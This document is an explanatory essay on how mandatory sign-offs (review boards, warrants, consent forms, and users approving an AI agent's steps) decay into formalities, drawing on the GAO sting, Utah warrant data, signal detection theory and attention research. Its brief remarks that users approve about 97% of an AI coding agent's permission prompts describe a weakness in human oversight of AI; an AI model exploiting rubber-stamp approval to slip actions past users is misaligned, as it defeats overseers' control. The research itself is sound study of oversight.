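# How mandatory sign-offs become formalities, and what keeps them meaningful

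## What is a mandatory sign-off meant to do, and how can its working be measured?

A mandatory sign-off is a recorded approval that a named person or group, the approver, must give before an action may go ahead. Patients sign consent forms before operations, judges sign warrants before police search a house, and programmers approve a colleague's code before it enters a product. An AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools to do things like run commands or send messages, may also stop and ask its user to allow the next step. Most rules that require a sign-off assume that the approver will apply scrutiny, meaning examination that could change the decision. But approvers can keep approving after they have stopped examining, and a sign-off given without scrutiny is ceremonial.

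Between January 2008 and March 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, ran a test that shows the difference. Its investigators invented a medical device, a company to make it and a researcher to run the trial, then sent the same plan for tests on people to three institutional review boards, the committees that approve such research in the United States. Kutz (2009) reported the results to Congress in his testimony, *Human Subjects Research*. One board asked for a consent form that a fifth-grader could read, received it, and approved the trial by seven votes to none. Its minutes called the device "probably very safe". The board had accepted a false statement that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device, although a quick search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance, and it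 never saw the animal studies that the plan mentioned. Another board asked for the results of those studies. The third, where one member called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and voted unanimously to reject the plan.

The approving board had held a full meeting, voted and kept minutes, but it had changed only the wording of a form. GAO had seen the same habit in 1996, when some boards spent one or two minutes on a review and looked mostly at the consent form.

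### The parts of a sign-off

A sign-off has six parts: the event that triggers it, the material the approver sees, the time available, the power to refuse, the record, and the blame if something goes wrong. A flaw in any of them can make the scrutiny fail.

The trigger may depend on the applicant's own word. GAO's invented device matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk", a class that normally needs the FDA's permission as well as a board's. The first board decided that it didn't need to assess the risk because of the false claim of clearance.

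What approvers see limits what they can find. The three boards received everything by email or fax, and none of them, including the two that balked, questioned the researcher's forged medical licence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, states more generally that the cues pointing to a problem must be accessible, observable and timely, and that monitoring gets worse when they are hidden, late or scattered across systems.

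Dividing the number of files by the number of reviewers shows roughly how much time each file can get. At the Department of Health and Human Services, three employees handled about 300 review board registrations and 300 "assurances" (institutions' promises to follow the research ethics rules) a month, or about 200 files each. GAO invented a company and achosen review board for it, which had a website and a mailbox, and the department approved the company's assurance. The law required the department to consider whether the named board was adequate, but the official in charge told GAO that doing so would take more staff.

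Some sign-offs carry more power to refuse than others. A review board may approve a plan, reject it or demand changes. A judge may deny a search warrant, but the police may then revise the application and resubmit it. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) followed 33,465 submissions through Utah's electronic warrant system from 2017 to 2020. Judges denied or officers withdrew about 10% of applications at the first attempt, and roughly seven in ten of those succeeded later. One application was submitted seventeen times. Whether such a refusal protects anyone depends on what the officer changes before resubmitting.

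What can be measured afterwards depends on which records are kept. Utah's system logged when a judge opened each application and when the judge decided it, which made the study by de Figueiredo and colleagues possible. But the state does not keep the text of refused applications for long, so the researchers could not compare them with the approved ones.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) is a study of laws that place people inside automated decisions. It argues that someone with the "power, information, judgment, and time" to decide can fairly be held responsible for the result. Someone who lacks these can still end up being blamed. The scholar M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because the nearest person takes the blame while the system keeps its reputation. The board that approved GAO's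 plan did have the power to refuse it, and it suffered for the approval. ProPublica identified the board as Coast IRB of Colorado, which announced that April that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

### Four purposes

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for requiring a human in a decision, and they criticize policymakers for rarely saying which one they intend. They argue that nobody can assess whether the requirement has worked unless the human's role is stated. Four purposes account for most sign-offs, inside and outside computing.

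The most obvious purpose of a mandatory sign-off is to find errors by having an approver look for requests that should not go ahead. A sign-off may instead exist to respect a person's choice, as when a patient decides about her own body. It may also make a particular person answerable for the action, or simply slow things down. Crootof and colleagues give the example of high-frequency trading, where a regulator could require human approval of each trade precisely because humans are slow.

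These purposes call for different tests. If a patient understands the risks of an operation and agrees to it against her family's advice, the sign-off has served its purpose, even if the operation goes badly. There is no outside standard by which her decision is wrong. Warrants do have such a standard, since the law requires probable cause, and a judge who approves an application without it has made a mistake.

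A sign-off can also fail at one purpose while it serves another. When a judge approves a warrant in under a minute, probably no one has looked hard for errors. But the officer still had to set out the grounds under oath, which takes some effort and leaves an account the officer must answer for. Among the documents that Utah's judges approved, the median length was 979 words. Similarly, a signature on an unread form may settle who is responsible without showing what the signer wanted. Crootof and colleagues also describe a "stand-in" role, in which a person's presence serves to show that something has been done, whether or not it has. They suspect that many of the humans now placed in automated systems play this role.

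### What an approval rate hides

The easiest figure to collect is the approval rate, the share of requests that the approver approves. The catch rate, the share of unacceptable requests that the approver refuses, is more useful for measuring how well a sign-off finds errors. The two rates can be almost unrelated.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 requests, 20 are bad. A careful approver refuses 90% of the bad ones and, by mistake, 1% of the good ones. A careless approver refuses 10% of the bad ones and 2.6% of the good ones, perhaps over a missing date or an unfamiliar name.

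| | Careful approver | Careless approver |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused (of 20) | 18 | 2 |
| Good requests refused (of 980) | about 10 | about 25 |
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.3% |
| Bad requests approved | 2 | 18 |
| Share of refusals that were right | 65% | 7% |

The approval rates are almost the same, but the careless approver lets through nine times as many bad requests. (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the same 97% approval rate for permission prompts, in which the company's coding agent asks its user to allow a particular action.) Counting correct decisions hardly helps, because bad requests are so rare. The careful approver is right 98.8% of the time and the careless one 95.7%, but someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

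Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such tasks, separates two abilities or habits that the approval rate mixes together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to the oversight of AI recommendations. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells flawed work from sound, and the criterion is how much evidence of a fault it takes before the overseer rejects something. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas. If H is the catch rate and F the share of good requests wrongly refused, then

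sensitivity d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), and criterion c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)],

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The careful approver scores about 3.6 for sensitivity and the careless one about 0.7. Their criteria are about 0.5 and 1.6, so the careless approver sees less and is also slower to object. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related complaint about research on AI-assisted decisions, which often reports accuracy and agreement with the machine and so misses shifts in the evidence that people demand.

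The theory also explains why a high approval rate can be proper. The best threshold for refusing depends on the ratio of good requests to bad ones, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes in deciding a good request to the stakes in deciding a bad one. In the example, good requests outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1. If refusing a good request did as much harm as approving a bad one, the approver should refuse only on evidence at least 49 times as likely to come from a bad request as from a good one. If approving a bad request did 49 times as much harm as refusing a good one, any evidence more likely to come from a bad request than from a good one would be enough.

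Approval rates also depend on applicants, who learn what an approver will refuse. Suppose they hold back 15 of the 20 bad requests when they face the careful approver. That approver now sees 985 requests, refuses about 14 and approves 98.5%. The careless approver deters nobody and still approves 97.3%, so the careful approver now has the higher approval rate.

In October 2013, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which rules on government requests for surveillance, wrote in its own defence that its approval statistics left out applications the government had altered or withheld, often after a sign that a judge would refuse. Over three months of that year, 24.4% of matters involved substantive changes. This is evidence of some scrutiny, but the court did its own counting, and the percentage doesn't show whether the changes were the ones that mattered. Lawfare compared the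 court's record with that of the courts that handle ordinary wiretaps, which refused 5 of 13,593 applications between 2008 and 2012. It also asked how many applications for search-and-seizure warrants change before a judge grants them. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, required by a 2015 law, now counts modified applications separately from those granted or denied.

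Utah's judges eventually approved 98% of the applications that officers did not withdraw. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "true baseline" for how many deserved approval. The rate could be high because police officers almost never submit weak applications or because judges miss the weak ones, and the researchers think both play a part. Comparing approvers with one another is slightly more informative. Some judges approved nearly everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. Unless those judges were receiving very different applications, they cannot all have been applying the same standard.

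### Other ways to measure scrutiny

Review time can reveal approvals that cannot have involved much reading. The median review of a warrant application in Utah lasted three minutes and three seconds, and about one in ten took a minute or less. At 238 words a minute, the average adult reading speed that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, the median approved application would take about four minutes to read. The recorded time ran from the opening of the file to the decision, so it overstates the time spent reading. The correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, though one would expect longer documents to take longer, as de Figueiredo told UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026). That low correlation is somewhat weaker evidence of cursory review than it appears, because a regression that controlled for other characteristics of the warrants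 and judges found that reviews took about one extra minute for every 600 words.

A short review may still be competent. Warrants for blood tests in drink-driving cases follow a formula, and judges approved them in a median of just under two minutes. Judges who had been criminal defence lawyers were on average more than two minutes faster than others, possibly because they knew where applications tend to be weak. A long review doesn't prove much either, because a file can sit open on a screen while its reader does something else. The difference between denials and approvals is more telling, as denials took a median of nearly seven minutes and approvals under three. De Figueiredo and colleagues read this as a sign that judges begin by expecting to approve, and finish quickly if everything looks normal.

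A comprehension test measures whether approvers can say what they have just approved. It suits sign-offs meant to respect a person's choice, because someone who cannot say what she agreed to has hardly chosen it. A low score is better evidence that a sign-off is failing than a high score is that it is working. A person may understand what she agreed to but have had no real way to refuse, and an official may understand a file without considering whether it should be approved.

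An observer can record things that a log doesn't, such as the questions an approver asks. In a 1985 study described by de Figueiredo and colleagues, Richard Van Duizend and colleagues observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds. Direct observation is labor-intensive (the Utah data cover some 400 times as many decisions), and people may take more care when someone is watching.

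Seeded tests come closest to measuring the catch rate itself. The tester places a known bad request among real ones and sees whether the approver refuses it. Out of ten such requests, the careful approver in the example should catch about nine and the careless one about one. Checking old approvals is much less efficient. In a random sample of 100 approvals by the careless approver, an auditor would expect to find about two bad requests, and would find none roughly one time in seven. The tester must also count wrongful refusals, since an approver who refuses everything would catch every bad request.

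The result holds only for the kind of fault the tester planted. Two of GAO's three boards caught a dangerous device, but all three missed a forged licence. One request per board can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, especially as GAO picked boards whose initial paperwork looked light.

Most sign-offs are meant to improve final outcomes, but outcomes are the hardest measure to interpret. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of its accusations wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The reviewers probably removed many errors, though they left an alarming number. But the cases they reviewed may have differed from the rest to begin with, so the gap doesn't reliably show how much the review achieved. Outcomes are also one-sided evidence, because when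 an approver refuses an action, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm.

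## Why do approvers stop examining what they approve?

Most approvals turn out well whether or not anyone read the file, so approvers seldom learn what their scrutiny achieved. Psychologists have studied what happens to attention under such conditions, mostly with computer warnings, X-ray images and radar screens. Sociologists have asked why organisations keep a procedure going after people stop paying attention. Both kinds of explanation probably apply to many approvals that have become formalities.

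### Repeated signals

Habituation is the weakening of attention to a signal that recurs without consequence. According to dual-process theory, a standard account of habituation, the brain forms a model of a signal when it first encounters it and automatically compares later signals with that model. If they match, the brain reduces its response and relies on the model. Someone who sees a familiar dialog box may therefore react to a memory of earlier boxes without taking in the new text. Attention recovers when the signal looks different. It also partly recovers after a rest, because the model fades.

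Habituation starts early. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans in which activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, tested whether people make worse decisions after seeing warnings repeatedly. The researchers built an app store and asked students to install and rank three of its apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The researchers warned them that some apps might be dangerous, and the students believed the store had no connection to the researchers. Among the 102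 students analyzed, those who always saw the same warning design refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. For students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the refusal rate fell from 87% to 76%.

The students may also have learned, correctly, that the risky apps did no harm. But both groups had the same chance to learn this, so the 21-point gap between them at the end is good evidence that attention had weakened. The 11-point fall among students with changing warnings could reflect habituation, boredom or a sensible inference that the apps were safe. Students refused risky apps more often after a day or more without such a warning, but not by enough to stop the overall decline.

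Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Cristian Bravo-Lillo and others showed people the same message many times in quick succession, then changed it. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. An approver who has just passed fifty identical forms may be no better at noticing that one line of the next form is different.

However, researchers have sometimes been too quick to blame habituation. Vance and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier studies of security warnings, and in seven of them the researchers had inferred habituation from other behaviour, such as ignoring warnings, instead of measuring it.

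People can also keep heeding repeated warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million security warnings in May and June 2013. Users clicked past only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and phishing (using fake sites to steal passwords). They clicked past 33% of Firefox's warnings about faulty certificates (the files that prove a website's identity) and 70.2% of Chrome's.

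Some of the Chrome data fit habituation well. The most common certificate error made up 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of those. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users clicked through 57.4%. Users also clicked through the most common error faster, about half the time within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

But the warnings also differed in how often they were right. Nearly every malware or phishing warning was correct, while certificate warnings often came from a badly configured server. An earlier study had found such false alarms at 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites. Users who had noticed this could pay attention to both kinds of warning and still choose to ignore the certificate ones. Part of the gap between the browsers may also exist because Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site and Chrome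 could not, so only Chrome repeated the warning at each visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

### Rare faults

People miss a target more often when it is rare, even if they are trying to find it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it by asking people to say whether cluttered pictures, somewhat like luggage X-rays, contained a tool. The searchers could look for as long as they liked, and were told after each answer whether it was right. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. After a long run of correct "absent" answers, they had sped up and were giving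 up in less time than they took, on average, to find a tool.

Others have repeated the result many times. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists demonstrations with letters, road hazards, luggage and medical images. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers demanded more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is a large change, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The effect was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign that weak results go unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons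 also lacked usable data.

The closest test to a real sign-off is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), which added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the ordinary hospital work of fourteen radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where they knew they were in a study and half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

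A clinic differs from a laboratory in more than the number of cancers, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that chance could explain. Taken at face value, those figures give a criterion of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, as the theory predicts. But sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 against 1.8. If only the criterion had shifted, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic. The rest of the difference in missed cancers between the two settings may be due to chance or some other effect of the setting.

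Researchers mainly disagree about whether searchers fail to see rare targets or just answer too fast. For *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the tool search with twenty young adults and gave half of them a key to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, people missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 31% when 2% did. With the key, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many had evidently noticed the tool just after pressing "absent".

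That explanation works well for rapid tasks, and it suggests that a chance to undo would help someone who clicks "approve" every few seconds. It works less well for slow tasks. Fleck and Mitroff expected radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, to be safe from this kind of error, but a later result from Evans and colleagues counts against that prediction. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts the explanation only "in some circumstances". The effect itself doesn't always appear, either. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, possibly because the task was easy.

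The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. So an approver who often catches common problems, such as missing dates, may still be poor at catching rare ones, such as forged licences.

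Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers were told the correct answer after each response, since most of that feedback confirmed there had been nothing to find. Most approvers get no such feedback, so the laboratory results may exaggerate their problem. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and stretch the definition of a fault as real faults become rarer. This might be one reason some review boards spend so much effort on the wording of forms.

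### Long watches

In 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He had people watch a clock hand and report its occasional irregular jumps, and they reported fewer as the session went on. This decline in vigilance often appears within half an hour. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) counts it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but adds that its cause remains unsettled. Some theorists think watching is demanding and drains mental resources, while others think it is dull and lets the mind wander. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) explains that people can become less sensitive to the signals, more cautious about reporting them, or both.

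It is also unclear how far the finding applies outside laboratories. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) searched a medical index and counted 608 studies of the decline, but only four from real workplaces. One reported a decline after 30 minutes among radar operators looking for submarines, and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft. Another found none among 16 operators handling live air traffic. Most approvers open one file after another, often at their own pace, and may stop between files, rather than watching a screen for a signal. Vigilance research therefore supports claims about tired approvers less strongly than the number of studies suggests, and any claim that people tire of approving an AI agent's actions needs separate evidence.

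### Machines and colleagues

Many approvers now receive a machine's recommendation along with the request. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a recommendation despite evidence against it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, showed this in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. They missed events that the computer failed to announce, and followed its wrong advice even when gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Participants without the computer did better at monitoring.

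Expertise reduces uncritical approval but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

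Accepting a machine's answer without checking it may be sensible if the system is right 99% of the time and checking takes an hour. Reliance is better described as bias when the contrary evidence is already in front of the approver, as it was in the flight task and on the mammograms.

People rely on one another in a similar way. In a well-known 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like a fellow student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear. A second approver also knows that someone else could act, although an approval is not an emergency. Pairing people up doesn't necessarily help them find rare targets either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and his colleagues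 tried having two searchers work together, and detection did not improve.

A second sign-off can let more bad requests through if each approver relaxes because of the other. One approver who catches 90% of bad requests lets through 10%. Two such approvers together let through 1%, but if their catch rates fall to 60%, they let through 16%. Each must catch at least 69% for the pair to do better than the single careful approver. These figures assume that the two approvers' mistakes are independent, but people with the same training who read the same file often miss the same things. In the GAO's test, all three review boards missed the forged medical licence.

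### When the organisation needs only the form

Many organisations don't notice or correct approvers who have stopped looking at what they approve. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many procedures because lawmakers, professions and the public expect a respectable organisation to have them. These procedures may not suit the daily work, so following them to the letter takes time and reduces output, but an organisation that drops them loses legitimacy. Many organisations therefore keep the procedure on paper and let staff work differently in practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. To protect this arrangement, managers avoid inspecting too closely and assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job.

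A sign-off easily becomes a formality, because approving something without examining it leaves the same record as a real review. This can happen even when no one is cynical. For example, the federal officials who accepted GAO's invented company had too many files to check each review board properly.

Meyer and Rowan did not test their theory, but later researchers found decoupling where they could compare promises with actions. James Westphal and Edward Zajac, in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), studied American companies that announced they would buy back their own shares, a step that investors liked. Some never bought any back, and this was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board.

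Outside inspection doesn't necessarily make approvers examine what they sign. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors cannot re-examine every decision, so they check whether a procedure exists and whether the files show that staff followed it. Organisations then learn to produce good files. An auditor who finds a signature on every form has learned little about how many errors the approvers catch, but the signatures are still reassuring. Power also noted that when an audit fails, the usual response is to demand more auditing. His account is an interpretation and doesn't measure how many audits are empty. Some people do fix real problems because an auditor is coming.

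Courts can help turn compliance into a formality, according to the legal sociologist Lauren Edelman. American civil rights law forbade discrimination at work without saying exactly what employers had to do. Employers responded with written policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices, which their lawyers and personnel managers came to treat as compliance. Judges then began to accept them as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues studied a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures without checking whether they worked. Edelman calls this symbolic compliance, and it gives employers less reason to make their procedures effective.

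Formal structures are not always symbolic, though. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Diversity training did little to bring more women and Black employees into management. Making particular people responsible for progress, such as a committee or a dedicated staff member, did more. The difference may be whether anyone suffers when the procedure fails.

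### What a careful look is worth

Suppose an approver can either wave a request through or examine it carefully. The careful look pays only if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the request is bad, d is the gain in catch rate from looking carefully, L is the loss if a bad request goes through, and c is the cost of looking. It helps to measure L and c in the same unit, such as minutes of working time.

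Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad (p = 0.001). A careful look takes one minute and raises the chance of catching a bad request by 80 percentage points (d = 0.8). If a bad request goes through, the organisation loses 50,000 minutes, but the approver loses only 500, perhaps to awkward meetings and extra paperwork.

| | Approver | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a bad approval (L) | 500 minutes | 50,000 minutes |
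| Value of one careful look (p × d × L) | 0.4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Cost of the look (c) | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Looking pays if bad requests exceed | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40,000 |

An approver may skip a check that would benefit the organisation because it takes more of her time than it saves her. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is bad, a one-minute check catches 80% of bad requests, and each one missed loses her 500 minutes and the organisation 50,000. Checking 1,000 requests would take her 1,000 minutes and save her an expected 400, while saving the organisation 40,000. Whenever the share of bad requests lies between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 400, the organisation benefits from checking but she has no selfish reason to do it. At 1 in 1,000, she would have a selfish reason only if her loss from each missed request rose above 1,250 minutes or checking became quick enough. If a court or an auditor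 accepts her signature as proof of care, her loss shrinks and she has even less reason to check.

A second safeguard gives the approver even less reason to look carefully. If a machine or a colleague has already removed 90% of the bad requests, p falls to 0.0001. By the same formula, a careful look is then worth 0.04 minutes to the approver and 4 minutes to the organisation, which would still gain from it.

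The chance that a look catches a problem, d, depends on what the approver can see. Looking longer at a faxed licence won't reveal a good forgery, so d is close to zero and the look is worth little even when the potential loss is large. A call to the licensing authority might take 20 minutes but reveal most forgeries. The organisation should still want the call at 40 minutes per request. Habituation also lowers d, because an inattentive look catches little.

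Approvers don't actually calculate like this, and many care about harm to patients or colleagues even when it doesn't affect them personally. The formula also leaves out mistaken refusals. If a careful look leads the approver to refuse 1% of good requests, and each mistake takes 20 minutes to sort out, that adds about 0.2 minutes per request, for a total of about 1.2 minutes. The extra time wouldn't change either decision in the example, but it could where delays do more damage.

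### When skipping the look is reasonable

Approvers have a serious argument for not examining every request. Akhawe and Felt write that it may be "safe and rational" to click through a false certificate warning. Evans and colleagues call the low-prevalence effect "probably adaptive" under most natural circumstances, because someone who thinks she has seen a very rare thing is usually mistaken. Requiring approvers to examine every request can waste more time than it saves. With the figures above, if a bad approval wasted only 500 minutes of everyone's time in total, approvers should not spend a minute on each request.

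The defence works only if L includes the losses of everyone affected. A patient who signs a form unread takes most of the risk herself and may reasonably decide to trust her surgeon, but an official who signs a file unread exposes strangers to the risk.

The approver also needs a way to estimate how often requests are bad that doesn't depend on her own approvals. If she never looks, she will see no bad requests, whether there are none or hundreds. She could rely on audits of past cases, reports of harm, or planted tests, such as the fake threats that airports insert into X-ray images. For very rare disasters, there may be no good estimate, even after a long record without failures. After 1,000 requests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, even if every failure would have been noticed.

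Skipping the check also makes sense only if the requests stay the same afterward. Ignoring server errors doesn't cause more of them, but applicants may learn that nobody reads their forms and submit more bad requests. If bad requests rise from 1 to 3 in 1,000, a careful look is worth 1.2 minutes of time even for the approver in the example, and she should start looking again. But she can't notice the rise unless someone tells her.

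Finally, nobody else should be relying on the approver's review. A colleague who receives a file with her signature may reasonably assume that someone has checked it, and skip a check he would otherwise have made.

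## What does a signed medical consent form show?

Patients often sign consent forms without reading them or understanding much of them. A surgeon who finds a signed form in a patient's file may therefore be wrong to conclude that the patient understood the operation and chose to have it.

American courts built up the law of consent case by case (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022, *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*). In 1905 a Minnesota court considered the case of a surgeon who had permission to treat a woman's right ear but operated on her left, and held that a surgeon could operate only as far as the patient had agreed. In 1914 a New York court called surgery without consent an assault. Both rulings depended on whether the patient had agreed. In 1957 a California court added that doctors must disclose the facts a patient needs for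 an intelligent decision, and in 1960 a Kansas court held that a doctor could be liable for an injury from a known risk he hadn't mentioned. Doctors now needed to be able to prove what they had told patients, and a signed form was an easy way to do it. Between 1975 and 1977, 25 states passed informed consent laws in the hope of reducing malpractice suits.

Consent to research has a separate history. In 1947 the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg set out a code requiring that anyone used in an experiment consent voluntarily and understand enough to decide. In its Declaration of Helsinki (1964), the World Medical Association asked doctors to normally get this consent in writing. US federal rules now generally require a signed form, which a review board must approve in advance.

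A signed consent form is a record of a conversation and, as *Role of the consent form in UK veterinary practice* points out, it does not prove consent. British law doesn't require a form for most treatments. A signature alone doesn't satisfy the legal doctrine either, which Meisel and Roth, in *Toward an Informed Discussion of Informed Consent* (1983), break into five parts: the doctor must disclose the relevant information, and the patient must be competent, understand the information, be free from undue pressure and actually decide. But courts have tended to assume that a competent patient who receives the information will understand it, and a failure to understand does not legally invalidate the consent, according to Purcaru, Preda and colleagues in *Informed Consent* (2014). A doctor worried about a lawsuit therefore has more reason to document what he said than to find out what the patient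 understood.

### Reading, understanding and remembering

In 2016 four doctors with no ties to the surgical teams interviewed 560 patients in nine hospitals in southern Italy, two to seven days after their operations. *Does written informed consent adequately inform surgical patients?* (Agozzino, Borrelli and colleagues, 2019) reports that 473 of them had received a consent form. All 473 forms were signed, a few by relatives, but only 52% of these patients said they had read the form thoroughly. Another 35% had not wanted to read it, and 7% had not had time. About 41% had received it hours before surgery or immediately before it. Among patients aged 60 or under, 61% had read it, compared with 32% of older patients.

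All the patients had signed, but the researchers interviewed only people who had gone through with surgery, so anyone who read the form and refused would have been missing from the sample. The patients' answers about their decisions are more useful. Of 444 who had received both the form and a spoken explanation, 70% said the information had not influenced their decision at all. Of the 135 who said it had influenced them at least a little, 90 credited mainly the conversation and three mainly the form. For most patients, the form apparently recorded a decision they had already made.

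Many of those who didn't read the form may have been content to trust the surgeon. But a signature doesn't show whether a patient deliberately left the decision to her doctor or was confused or afraid to ask.

Purcaru and colleagues tried to observe patients' interest directly. At a medical centre in Brasov, Romania, in 2013, investigators wrote down every question that 68 patients asked before deciding whether to join one of four drug trials. Over 60 to 90 minutes, the patients read a brochure, could ask questions, and then discussed the trial with an investigator. They learned only afterwards that their questions had been counted. Twenty-four asked nothing. The other 44 asked 92 questions, including 16 about side effects and 4 about whether the drug worked. Purcaru and colleagues suspect that patients lacked interest or understanding, but also mention that Romanians had long learned to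 treat questioning as insubordination. A patient may also ask nothing because the brochure was clear.

Tests of what patients know give a more direct answer. The National Quality Forum (2005), an American healthcare standards body, cites studies in which 18% to 45% of patients could not recall the major risks of their surgery, and one in which 44% did not know exactly what operation they were having. *Quality of an Informed Consent Prior to a Surgical Intervention?* (Kurt, Ucar and Atac, 2016) surveyed 400 patients in Ankara on the third day after surgery. Only 26% knew the name of their operation, though 78% knew the name of their disease. Research participants do little better. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of studies from 1961 to 2006 in which 50% of participants adequately understood that chance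 would decide their treatment, 50% understood the risks, and 44% understood that they could withdraw. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed newer work and again found limited understanding.

Meisel and Roth warned long ago against reading too much into such figures. They examined dozens of studies and judged most of them "worse than anecdote and speculation", because lawmakers might trust them for looking scientific. Many researchers measured recall, but a patient can understand a risk, weigh it properly, and forget it within days. Researchers also need a record of what the doctor said, since a patient can't understand a risk that nobody mentioned. Meisel and Roth concluded that the evidence did not show whether informed consent was feasible, and that the case for requiring it rested mainly on values.

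Their warning still applies to several of the newer results. The Turkish patients answered while recovering from surgery, and someone can know that a surgeon removed her gallbladder without knowing the word "cholecystectomy". Scores also depend heavily on the test. In *Understanding Informed Consent* (2026), Romanian participants averaged 6.81 out of 8 on questions about a standard consent scenario, although nobody has established what score on that test counts as adequate. The research supports the conclusion that a signature is poor evidence of understanding, but it doesn't give a reliable percentage of patients whose consent is uninformed.

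### Who gains from the signature

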